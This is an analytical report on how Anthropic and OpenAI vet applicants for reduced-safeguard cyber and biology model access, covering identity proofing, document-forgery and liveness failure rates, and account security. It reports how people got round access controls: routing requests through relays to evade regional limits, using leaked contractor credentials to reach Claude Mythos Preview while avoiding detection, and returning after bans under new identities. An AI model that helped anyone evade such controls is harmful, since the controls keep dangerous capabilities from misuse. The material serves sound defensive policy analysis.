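A CVP tier covers security work only on the organization's own systems, so this testing firm needs a second approval to use the model for clients. That approval lets it offer a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. To apply, the firm has to explain how the service runs and name a security contact and the company officer who signs off. It can't apply until it has a tier, and the review takes about another week. By Anthropic's targets, the firm would wait at least three weeks in total before using Red Team Access for a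 client.

### What OpenAI publishes about Daybreak

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. It covers much the same work as Anthropic's Defense Access, along with secure code review and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Only approved businesses can get Red, except for a few individuals, and OpenAI offers no way to apply for an exception.

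To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organization must already have Daybreak Red, obtain approval for that particular model and pass a check of its security setup. All organizations with Daybreak Red can use the older GPT-5.6-Cyber without the additional approval or security check.

A tester's tier also determines how new a model they can use with fewer refusals. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red loosens the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic includes its most capable models in every tier. An independent researcher who qualifies for both programs would therefore get reduced safeguards on Anthropic's newest models but only on some of OpenAI's older ones.

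OpenAI's instructions are much vaguer about proof. An applicant may have to describe its organization, cybersecurity abilities and planned defensive work, and provide "verification or trust information". Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. The help pages don't specify which certificates or past work count, what Red requires beyond the requirements for Blue, or what would qualify an organization for GPT-6 Cyber. They also give no target review time.

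The four-person firm could apply as a business, and the help pages don't rule it out for its age or size. But it would have no list of requirements to check itself against. If verification fails, OpenAI does not let its support staff explain the checks or override the result, so the firm might not know whether to get a certification, find a better reference or give up.

Keeping the criteria private has some advantages. An attacker who reads Anthropic's list learns that a single CVE credit may be enough and can try to get one. OpenAI's reviewers can also approve an unusual applicant who meets none of Anthropic's listed criteria. But an attacker can keep applying to OpenAI with different stories, and an honest small firm may not have time to guess what the reviewer wants. OpenAI could at least publish examples of evidence it usually accepts, without promising that they will be enough.

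### The biology programs

Biologists apply through separate programs. For users without approval, Claude Fable 5.1 passes requests that Anthropic considers dual-use to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the affected fields. An August update cut the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85%. Even so, Anthropic's help center advised against using Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

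Anthropic's alternative is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. In early September 2026 the program was an invitation-only trial, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy in the field, observed that Anthropic had described the vetting only in general terms. According to Anthropic's undated product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply, and the model is available to vetted life scientists. The page gives 30 days as the default data retention period but doesn't list credentials or documents that would qualify a laboratory.

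OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The review considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some beneficial research.

Proof of legitimate work is harder to define in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a computer system can agree to a test, and the tester can show that agreement to a reviewer. Nobody can give that permission on behalf of everyone who might catch a modified virus. A software company can also fix a flaw after learning about it, but a method for making a virus spread more easily may stay dangerous for decades.

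The nearest equivalent to the owner's permission is approval from a biosafety committee. The University of Vermont's *IBC Policies and Procedures* says that federal guidelines require institutions to have such a committee, with authority to approve projects that use recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning recombined or artificially made DNA or RNA. An approval letter would be useful evidence for an AI developer because it names a specific project that people who know the laboratory have reviewed.

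But many projects have no such letter. The guidelines bind institutions that take certain federal funding, so a privately funded company may never have needed a committee. As of August 2024, the only federal biosafety rules with enforceable legal penalties were those for a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). A draft policy from NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, would cover a wider range of work with biohazards, but only in laboratory settings. Protein design is one of the things these models do best, but someone who does it entirely on a computer would seem to fall outside the policy.

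Affiliation with a respectable institution is also weaker evidence in biology than in security. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* summarizes five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work had links to a military research institute. Another case involved a grant application from a state-associated laboratory with access to high-containment facilities, for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Some of these applicants could probably have proved their affiliation and shown that they had proper facilities if an AI developer had asked, but the worry was about the research itself and who might use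 the results.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for checking users instead of relying on checks of model outputs. Current systems can't reliably tell whether a biological output is dangerous, so the paper proposes that a developer also ask whether it trusts the person requesting it. The proposal borrows from anti-money-laundering rules that require banks to know their customers. The argument about outputs is persuasive, and checking users would stop an anonymous person with no scientific background, but it would do less to stop a real scientist at a real institute who plans dangerous work. For that, a developer would need to review the project as well as the person and have a biologist read the proposal. A security program can make more use of public registries.

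### Who is left out

Independent penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, can get Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, but neither company lets an individual apply for the tier designed for their work. A one-person company can't meet Anthropic's criteria for smaller firms, which require two certified testers, but it could meet the criteria for testing firms if it earned a CVE credit in its own name. The restriction to organizations may therefore exclude a tester with ten years' experience and no company while admitting a less experienced one who has a qualifying company.

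People can also qualify by joining an approved team, though this is slow for freelancers. After approval, Anthropic lets an organization add people to Red Team Access only if they belong to the team named in its application. Bug bounty hunters are better off because Defense Access covers independent research within a bounty program's rules.

Some organizations can't qualify because of where they are. OpenAI can't approve an account for Daybreak in an unsupported region, whatever its owner can prove, and OpenAI's troubleshooting page doesn't list the regions. Governments can also narrow access. After export controls on Claude Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic restored the model for a set of US organizations with the US government's approval.

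Regional limits also don't reliably stop people willing to break the rules. In the chikungunya case, the user reached Claude through an intermediary platform that made the request appear to come from the United States. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator returned with new identities and kept using resellers. A hospital's security team in the same region probably wouldn't risk evading the limits, so it would have no access.

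An applicant's cloud provider can also affect whether they qualify. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which many companies use AI models, doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that the CVP requires by default. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from its data retention rules.

Scientists without access to the verification programs can still get help with costs. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a team plan to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Neither offer loosens the safeguards, which is what a virologist who keeps being sent to a weaker model needs.

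Defenders who don't qualify can still use the public models for everyday work, including looking for vulnerabilities in source code they own. If they need an exploit to test a patch, they can hire an approved firm and receive its finished report. Anthropic is also accepting applications for defensive products whose customers never direct the model or see its raw output. A small company in a supported country could get much of the benefit this way, if it can afford the service. An organization in an unsupported region would first have to find a provider whose agreement with the developer allows such customers.

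## How is an applicant's identity verified, and what does that prove?

Credentials help only if they belong to the applicant. A stranger could apply under an experienced tester's name, so developers also need identity proofing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide this process into three steps, after which the applicant gets an account.

### From a claimed name to an account

Suppose an independent researcher applies for Defense Access with a driver's license. The checker first collects enough details to single out one person, since many people can share a name. NIST requires a government identifier, such as the license number, and recommends adding the full name, date of birth and an address.

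The checker then validates the document and the details. Software checks for tampering and for security features such as holograms, and compares any barcode with the printed text. The checker must also compare the details with the issuer's records, or with a source that draws on them. For a US driver's license, the issuer is a state's motor vehicle department.

Next, the checker needs to link the document to the applicant. The applicant usually takes a selfie, which software compares with the portrait on the license. A liveness check tests whether the camera is filming a live person or a photo, mask or screen. NIST doesn't allow personal questions, such as one about a previous address, as a substitute.

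Finally, the checker links the verified identity to an account by attaching sign-in methods to the account. If this happens in a later session, NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* calls for a code or a biometric comparison to confirm the same person has returned. Otherwise an intruder could attach their own key to an account someone else had just verified. OpenAI makes individuals register a hardware key before the identity check starts, and anyone who loses access because their sign-in setup lapsed has to repeat the check. NIST also requires a notice to an address the checker has validated, which gives identity theft victims a chance to find out.

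These steps stop different attacks. The face comparison catches a thief with someone else's genuine license, but not a forger who prints their own photo on a fake one, because the selfie and the portrait show the same person. Checking the records may not help either if the forger copied a real person's details. The checker can then stop the forger only by spotting the fake or comparing the selfie with the photo in the issuer's files.

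### The three assurance levels

NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) and grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. A phone account or a corporate ID card is fair, and a physical driver's license is strong. A US passport is superior only if the checker verifies the digital signature on its data; otherwise it is strong at most.

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Remote or on site | Remote or on site | On site, with a trained agent present or on video at a controlled kiosk |
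| Evidence | One piece of any grade | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Link to the applicant | Face comparison, or a code sent to a linked address or account | Similar methods with tighter rules, applied to every piece if remote | Face or other biometric comparison, with a sample kept |
| Main threats | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities | Basic forgery, stolen documents | Advanced forgery and theft |

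Anthropic asks individuals for one physical government photo ID and may also require a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A driver's license alone would not meet IAL2 unless Persona, the company that runs the checks, also verifies something else, such as the applicant's phone account. A passport alone could meet IAL2 if Persona reads its chip. Phone-based checks typically read the chip when one is available, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), but Anthropic doesn't say whether Persona does.

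Anthropic also doesn't say whether Persona compares applicants' details with official records, which even IAL1 requires. It is therefore unclear which level, if any, the process meets, though IAL3 seems ruled out because applicants use their own phones. OpenAI publishes even less. Its troubleshooting page mentions identity verification for individuals and a separate intake for enterprises, but doesn't list the accepted documents or mention a selfie.

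Anthropic also refuses mobile driver's licenses, which is a little odd because a checker can verify a digitally signed credential mathematically, without judging whether a picture of a plastic card looks right.

IAL2 seems a sensible minimum for most testers, and a developer could state it as an objective requirement. An in-person check would burden a volunteer who maintains open-source software in a remote town, but it seems more reasonable for Specialized Access, which Anthropic limits to 25 users per organization.

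### Does the applicant speak for the company?

NIST's levels cover only people, so a developer needs another way to verify an organization. Anthropic asks for the organization's legal name, address and business registration number. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* lets US banks rely on similar proof, such as certified articles of incorporation or a government-issued business license. But company registers are often public, so anyone can copy a real firm's name and number. The number therefore shows that the firm exists, but not that the applicant is connected to it.

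To connect an applicant to their organization, Anthropic asks the applicant for their own photo ID, and possibly a selfie. It also tells organizations to apply from an account on their own email domain, if they have one. Control of a company mailbox is decent evidence that someone works there, as long as the reviewer knows the company's real domain and doesn't mistake a lookalike for it.

An applicant's authority to act for the company is harder to establish. Anthropic accepts an organization's application only from an owner or administrator of its Claude account. This proves that the applicant controls the account, but a junior employee who set it up could apply without anyone senior knowing. Anthropic could ask for a company officer's sign-off at this stage, as it already does for client work, and call that officer on a number from the company's website.

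Banks also have to ask who owns a corporate customer. Under the *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, a bank must identify each person who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it. A person who holds 20% through one company and 16⅔% through another counts, with a total of 36⅔%. One gap in the rule is that if five people own 20% each, the bank only has to identify the person in charge. Another is that the bank can generally accept the customer's account of its ownership unless it has reason for doubt.

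Anthropic doesn't list ownership among the details it asks for, so an attacker who bought a small testing firm could pass the business check with a real registration number and a real employee as the applicant. Asking small firms to name their owners would make this harder, and answering would take an honest firm a few minutes.

### What banks ask besides identity

In April 2026, OpenAI cited "strong KYC and identity verification" as an example of clear, objective criteria for access. KYC, or "know your customer", is the banking term for finding out who a customer is and what they are likely to do. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four duties for banks, and a photo ID helps with only one of them.

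| Bank's duty | Closest step for a trusted tester |
|---|---|
| Identify and verify the customer | Photo ID, selfie, business registration |
| Identify who owns and controls a company | No published step |
| Understand the purpose of the account | Applicant's description of the planned work |
| Watch for suspicious activity and keep information current | Safeguard classifiers and logs |

FinCEN expects a bank to connect the last two duties by using what it learned when it opened the account, such as how many deposits the customer would typically make in a month, to spot activity that doesn't fit. A developer could do the same. If a hospital's security team said it would analyze malware, and its account was later used to request exploits against power-station equipment, a reviewer would have reason to contact the team, though it might only have taken on new work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI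 explains in its help pages whether anyone compares a tester's activity with the application.

Helton (2026), a security professional whom Anthropic had approved for the CVP, compares the program to KYC in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In this comparison, a classifier that blocks unusual commands does the job of a bank's baseline of a customer's normal activity. The analogy is loose, because a bank's baseline is specific to one customer, while a safeguard classifier usually applies the same rules to everyone in a tier. Helton also found the verification "wasn't exactly robust" and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 would still write ransomware after approval. This was one user's experience in April, before Anthropic introduced the three tiers.

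KYC is also less objective than OpenAI's description suggests. The eCFR requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. FinCEN doesn't prescribe risk categories or a schedule for updating customer information, and it lets banks ask for more information when they think the risk is higher. A developer that copied the whole system would have to make many of its own judgements about whom to trust, as well as check documents.

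### How often the checks fail

NIST sets maximum error rates for automated checks, and the limit for documents is the loosest. Face comparison may wrongly match at most one impostor in 10,000, a remote liveness check must accept fewer than 7% of spoofing attempts, and a document check may accept up to 10% of forgeries. The document limit came from earlier tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

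Many products do worse than that. In 2025 DHS tested seven document-checking systems on Maryland and California IDs and on forgeries supplied with the help of its investigators' lab. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's threshold. One of the five rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so a forgery was more likely to pass than a genuine ID. Only one of the seven systems met the thresholds for both kinds of error.

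DHS anonymized the systems, so these figures can't be used to tell how well Persona's would do. The test was also narrower than the task AI developers face, since Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries. In the earlier DHS tests, accuracy varied with the state that issued the ID and the phone used to photograph it.

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) finds that AI image generators can imitate the general appearance of an ID, but not the material details that forensic experts examine. A forged ID can still pass if the checker doesn't look for those details, or if the photo is too poor to show them. Criminals have already passed real verification checks with deepfaked or altered documents. A developer should therefore reject blurry images, even though this will annoy some honest applicants.

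Selfie checks did better in the DHS tests. Five of the 16 systems that matched a selfie to an ID met all the department's goals in a trial with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The best of the 18 liveness systems the department tested accepted none of the attacks, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports, but results varied widely between products.

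The liveness tests covered presentation attacks, in which someone holds a picture up to the camera or wears a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a deepfake video directly into the software, bypassing the camera. NIST considers every kind of remote identity proofing vulnerable to injection attacks in some way. It requires checkers to look for signs of a fake camera and, in live video sessions, to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. It acknowledges that liveness checks can't stop every injection attack.

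*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* cites earlier work in which a single photograph was enough to make an animated face that fooled commercial liveness systems. The paper explores a possible defense that uses a phone's motion sensors to detect whether someone is really holding the phone up for a selfie. It is too early to rely on this defense, because the dataset has only 375 recordings from 30 people and the attacks are simulated.

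An attacker can also target the result of the check instead of the images. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of ID fraud, covers tampering with the checker's score and faking the message that reports the outcome. An AI developer that relies on an outside vendor therefore needs to confirm that a "verified" message came from the vendor.

Even a perfect check of the applicant wouldn't cover colleagues who share the access. Anthropic relies on the employer's own background checks to vet them, but employers can be deceived. In July 2025, according to the US Justice Department, a court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at over 300 US companies under stolen identities. A security firm could unknowingly hire such a worker and add them to its approved team. One case doesn't show how common hiring fraud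 is, but it suggests that developers should themselves verify each user of the most permissive tiers.

### OpenAI's verification error

Verification can also fail because the developer makes a mistake. In 2026, OpenAI corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It called the issue its own error and asked the account holders to verify again. They had to reapply under the current eligibility rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

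OpenAI hasn't explained on its help page what went wrong or how many people lost access. The process may have approved people it should have rejected, or it may have failed to record valid checks. If OpenAI could no longer tell which approvals were sound, removing access was probably right. But a tester midway through investigating a break-in would have lost a tool through no fault of their own. A short grace period with closer monitoring would have been kinder where the risk allowed it.

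The episode also shows a weakness of automated requirements. A software fault can affect everyone who passed through the check, whereas a reviewer's bad judgement affects one application. Developers can limit the damage by recording which version of the check each tester passed, so they can quickly find the affected accounts.

### Privacy, wrongful rejection and exclusion

Applicants have to trust another company with sensitive data. Persona collects and holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic, which can view them when needed, such as for an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic doesn't train models on the data. Anthropic's contract limits Persona to using the data for verification and fraud prevention, and requires Persona to delete it within time limits Anthropic sets, though the help page doesn't give a number of days. When Anthropic announced the checks in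 April, some users worried that their data might be used for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

Those worries seem reasonable even if everyone keeps their promises. A foreign intelligence service would want a collection of passports belonging to people who write exploits, and a person can't change their face after a breach. Publishing the retention period would help applicants decide whether to accept the risk.

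Some honest people will also fail the check. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* describes an earlier US government test of five vendors, in which 10.5% to 53.1% of legitimate attempts failed, depending on the vendor. One vendor's system worked less well for people with darker skin, while the two most accurate systems performed similarly across demographic groups. So the choice of vendor matters a lot for fairness as well as security. NIST requires a face-matching system's error rate for any demographic group to be no more than 25% higher than its overall rate.

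Retrying a failed check helps if the photo was blurry, but it helps less if the license is worn or the software handles the applicant's face badly, because the same problem will probably recur. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form. OpenAI may offer another attempt but doesn't guarantee approval.

Others can't start because they lack an accepted document. Anthropic rejects expired IDs and temporary paper ones, so a researcher whose renewed license is still in the mail has to wait or use a passport. A refugee may have neither a license nor a passport. By contrast, US banks that verify people by means other than documents must have a procedure for customers who can't show a current photo ID, and may check public databases or references from other banks, according to the eCFR.

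NIST recommends a similar backup, a "trusted referee" whom the checker has trained to assess unusual cases. The referee can consider other documents or speak to someone who vouches for the applicant. This brings back some discretion, but the referee has to record the evidence and the reason for refusing anyone. NIST also suggests limiting what people can do after such an exception, or monitoring them more closely. AI developers might do this by starting the person on the lowest tier.

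### Accountability, bans and intent

A verified name makes it possible to hold someone responsible. NIST gives accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing how much water a dam releases, as one reason for identity proofing. If someone uses a tester's account to attack a hospital, the developer knows whom to contact and can give investigators a name. Knowing that they can be identified may also deter some people from misusing the model.

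Identity verification can also make bans harder to evade. Someone banned from an anonymous account needs only a new email address to return. If identity is verified, they need another person's documents and a way past the face check, or an accomplice willing to apply. A determined group can sometimes still return, as the user whom Anthropic banned over the chikungunya work did with new identities, but each attempt takes more effort.

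To enforce such a ban, the developer has to recognize the person when they apply again. NIST allows a checker to search for a new applicant's face among those already on file, provided that no more than one search in 1,000 wrongly flags a match. That could mean ten false matches among 10,000 honest applicants, so NIST requires a person to review each match before anyone is refused. Someone also has to keep banned users' biometric data for these searches, which conflicts with deleting it promptly. Anthropic doesn't say whether Persona runs searches like this. When a company applies, the developer would need to know who owns it, or a banned firm could reapply under a new name.

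Identity checks don't reveal what an applicant intends to do. A skilled researcher who plans to sell exploits to criminals can pass them with a genuine passport and selfie. NIST's guidelines don't cover decisions about whether someone is suitable for a service, and OpenAI lists stronger verification and "clearer signals of intent" as separate controls that riskier capabilities need.

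## How secure must the tester's own accounts and systems be?

An intruder who uses someone else's approved access never has to pass an identity check. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had reached the model this way on the day of the announcement.

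### The unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The group backed up its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. It had used the model regularly, but reportedly avoided offensive tasks to avoid detection. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group still had access when Bloomberg published.

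Anthropic confirmed to reporters only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its third-party vendor environments. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far detected no breach outside that environment.

Reports differ on what the contractor's employee did. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says the employee appears to have been involved "at least in part", while Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker got in first and then gave others access. It is also unclear how the vendor's staff signed in and whether the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, as Bloomberg's source claimed.

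The contractor was one of Anthropic's suppliers, not a trusted tester, so conditions on testers would not have covered it. But someone could lend or steal a tester's access in the same way, so the case is useful for judging those conditions.

### Which conditions would have stopped it?

Knowing where a model is should not be enough to use it. If the employee's account had no permission to use Mythos, the system should have refused the request, wherever the group sent it. So either the account had that permission or the system did not check for it. On the Console and Enterprise plans, the CVP sensibly withholds access even from an approved organization until an administrator assigns that access to a particular workspace or role.

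How much the other conditions would have helped depends on whether the employee was a victim or a willing participant.

| Condition | If outsiders stole the credentials | If the employee lent them |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Probably stops them | Stops them unless the employee signs in for them or hands over the key |
| Access only from approved networks or devices | Stops them unless they control a machine inside | Stops direct use, but the employee can pass on their requests |
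| Credentials that expire quickly | Ends their access unless they steal new ones | Does little, since the employee can supply new ones |
| Background checks | No effect | Helps only if something in the employee's past gave a warning |

IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) concludes that the group relied on ordinary, well-known techniques. This is mildly encouraging because standard security controls work against such techniques. Those controls are less effective against a willing insider, who can always enter requests for someone else.

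A server that rejects every request from an unknown network has access control built into its architecture. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told SiliconANGLE that the case shows "access controls are a policy, not an architecture", but that describes controls a company only promises to have.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 95% with 3,000 people and about 7% with 75, the CVP's limit for Red Team Access. That limit applies to each organization, so 40 organizations at the limit would together have 3,000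 users.

### Phishing-resistant sign-in

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity beyond the password, often a six-digit code. A fake website can collect the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. Venable's *Phishing resistant MFA Fact vs Fiction*, a white paper hosted by a maker of security keys, warns that attackers can automate this and run it cheaply on a large scale.

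FIDO2, the standard behind most hardware security keys, prevents phishing through fake sign-in sites. When a tester registers a key with a website, the key creates a secret that works only for that site's address. At each sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, and the key signs it along with the address the browser is actually visiting. A fake site has a different address, so it never receives a signature the real site would accept. CMS's *CISO Memo 26-05*, which sets sign-in rules for the US agency that runs Medicare, ranks FIDO2 and similar methods second in preference, behind government smart cards and equivalents.

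The protection covers only signing in. Afterwards, the browser holds a session token so that the tester doesn't have to sign in again for every page, and malware on the computer can copy that token.

OpenAI requires individuals with Daybreak access to turn on a stricter account setting called Advanced Account Security and register at least one hardware key. The key's model must have a current FIDO2 certification, which anyone can look up in a public directory, and the key must keep its secret permanently inside the device. A passkey (the same kind of secret, saved on a phone or in a password manager) doesn't count, because software can often copy it to other devices.

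When a tester registers a hardware key, OpenAI requires proof of the key's model through a process called attestation. The key signs a statement of its model using a certificate built in by the manufacturer, and OpenAI verifies the signature. This stops a tester from registering software that imitates a hardware key. It also lets OpenAI exclude particular models, and two made by TrustKey are currently ineligible.

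Individuals lose Daybreak approval if they switch off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. To regain it, they need a new identity check and a new review. The condition is highly objective because OpenAI's software can check it at any time, and testers know the consequence in advance. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* lists the deadline as September 1, 2026, but OpenAI's help page now gives existing users until October 1.

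One weak point is that only one of the account's two required sign-in methods has to be a qualifying hardware key, and the other can be an ordinary passkey. OpenAI's help page has instructions to register the hardware key but not to use it every time, so a thief who copied the passkey might never need the hardware. Requiring the hardware key whenever someone turns Daybreak on would fix this, but it would be somewhat annoying.

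Attackers also commonly get into accounts by persuading a support agent to reset them. OpenAI blocks this by not letting its support staff bypass the setting or add a sign-in method. A tester who loses every sign-in method needs a saved recovery key and must then wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice if a thief is trying to recover the account. A tester who also loses the recovery keys may lose the account permanently, so it is worth registering a second hardware key and storing it elsewhere.

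Advanced Account Security isn't available for accounts that an enterprise manages. Organizations have a separate onboarding process, and OpenAI's help page doesn't specify which sign-in methods they must use, although the exact sign-in requirements for volunteers with Daybreak Blue are public.

### Accounts, devices, networks and staff

Anthropic requires company-domain accounts for its two upper tiers, which mostly helps when someone leaves. The company can close a former employee's work mailbox, but not a personal one they used to sign up. Single sign-on (SSO) makes this more reliable because staff sign in to everything through the company's identity system, so the company can cut someone off by disabling one account. However, an intruder who takes over that system can also get into everything. Anthropic asks for SSO only at the Specialized tier, though a Red Team organization with 75 users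 probably has more departures to track.

Organization-controlled devices reduce the risk from stolen session tokens. A company can require updates and encryption on its own laptops, limit what people install, and erase one that goes missing. It has little control over an employee's home computer, where other family members may also install software. The Specialized tier adds "managed devices with malware protection". Anthropic doesn't explain how a managed device differs from an organization-controlled one, but presumably central software has to enforce the company's settings. None of this protects the model if a tester can sign in from any machine, so the company also needs to block sign-ins from devices it doesn't recognize.

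Outbound network controls limit where a tester's machine can connect. They make it harder for malware to send out stolen keys or a newly written exploit, and they help keep an AI agent on the systems it is supposed to test. Penetration testers will find these controls awkward because they work on other people's systems, and the list of permitted destinations changes with every client. A team in a hurry may be tempted to permit every destination. A reviewer could check for this by asking to see the list from a recent job, with the client's name removed.

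With an IP allowlist, which OpenAI uses for GPT-6 Cyber, the developer accepts requests only from internet addresses that the tester has registered, so a thief who copies a key can't use it from an unregistered address. But a visitor on the office network may share the tester's address, and an intruder who controls a machine inside the office also gets past the allowlist.

Background checks are the only condition here aimed at people with legitimate access. They can reveal a past fraud conviction or an invented job history, but not whether someone will commit a first offense. No public report suggests that a check would have flagged the employee in the Mythos case. The law on checks varies by country, which may be why Anthropic doesn't specify what they must cover, but Anthropic could at least set a minimum, such as confirming identity and previous employment.

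### What Anthropic requires in each tier

Organizations attest to these controls when they apply. The Defense Access conditions change on December 15, 2026.

| Condition | Defense, now | Defense, from December 15 | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Any kind | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
| API keys, in the application | Replaced every seven days | No static or long-lived keys | Replaced every seven days | Replaced every seven days |
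| API keys, in the Console | Must expire within seven days | Off | Off | Off |
| Company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SSO, managed devices with malware protection | No | No | No | Yes |

The two rows on API keys seem to conflict. An organization applying for Red Team Access attests that it replaces its keys every seven days, but once approved, it must turn keys off in the Console before the workspace will work. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

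The two instructions are compatible, since an organization without keys has none to replace. The seven-day rule may be meant for testers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, where the Console's settings might not apply, or it may be older text that nobody has updated. A Red Team applicant planning to use the Console should prepare to work without API keys.

From December 15, the application wording will be stricter for Defense Access than for the more permissive tiers, which is almost certainly unintentional. An organization that reads only the application list could spend a week automating key replacement and then find that it can't use keys at all. Anthropic could prevent this by adding a sentence to its help page.

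Anthropic addresses its list of controls to organizations and doesn't say whether an independent researcher on a Pro plan will also need phishing-resistant MFA from December 15. It would be odd to exempt them, since an individual's account is no harder to phish than a company's.

### Replacing API keys with short-lived tokens

A program that runs on its own, such as a nightly scan, is called a workload, and it still needs a way to identify itself without a key. Anthropic recommends its *Workload Identity Federation* (WIF), which relies on an identity system the tester already uses, such as Okta or a cloud provider's.

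1. The workload asks the tester's identity system for a signed statement of what it is.
2. It sends this statement to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic verifies the signature and compares the details with rules that the tester has set.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token that soon expires.

The token belongs to a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, each workload can have its own service account, permissions and audit log entries. If ten programs share one key, the log can't show which of them sent a strange request. If each has its own service account, the tester can trace the request to one program and shut it off without stopping the other nine.

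WIF moves the risk to the identity system and the rules that decide which jobs get a token. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* describes how this works for automated jobs on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. GitHub's statement names the repository (the project's folder of code) and the event that started the job. A strict rule accepts only jobs from one protected branch of the code. A rule that accepts every job in the repository gives a token to anyone who can start one, which could include a former contractor whose account was never removed.

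### How long a stolen credential stays useful

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime and nobody notices, the credential will keep working for half its lifetime on average. For a credential with lifetime L, the chance that it still works at a shorter time t after the theft is 1 − t/L.

| Credential | Average time left | Chance it works after 10 minutes | Chance it works after a day |
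|---|---|---|---|
| One-year key | 182.5 days | Almost 100% | 99.7% |
| Seven-day key | 3.5 days | 99.9% | 86% |
| 12-hour key | 6 hours | 99% | 0% |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 83% | 0% |

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, documents short-term keys for Claude that last 12 hours by default. Workload identity federation (WIF) issues a kind of token that commonly lasts one hour.

Shortening a key's lifetime from one year to seven days cuts the average exposure by a factor of 52, and shortening it from seven days to one hour cuts it by another factor of 168. The December change will therefore reduce Defense Access's exposure by a larger factor than the seven-day limit did compared with yearly replacement.

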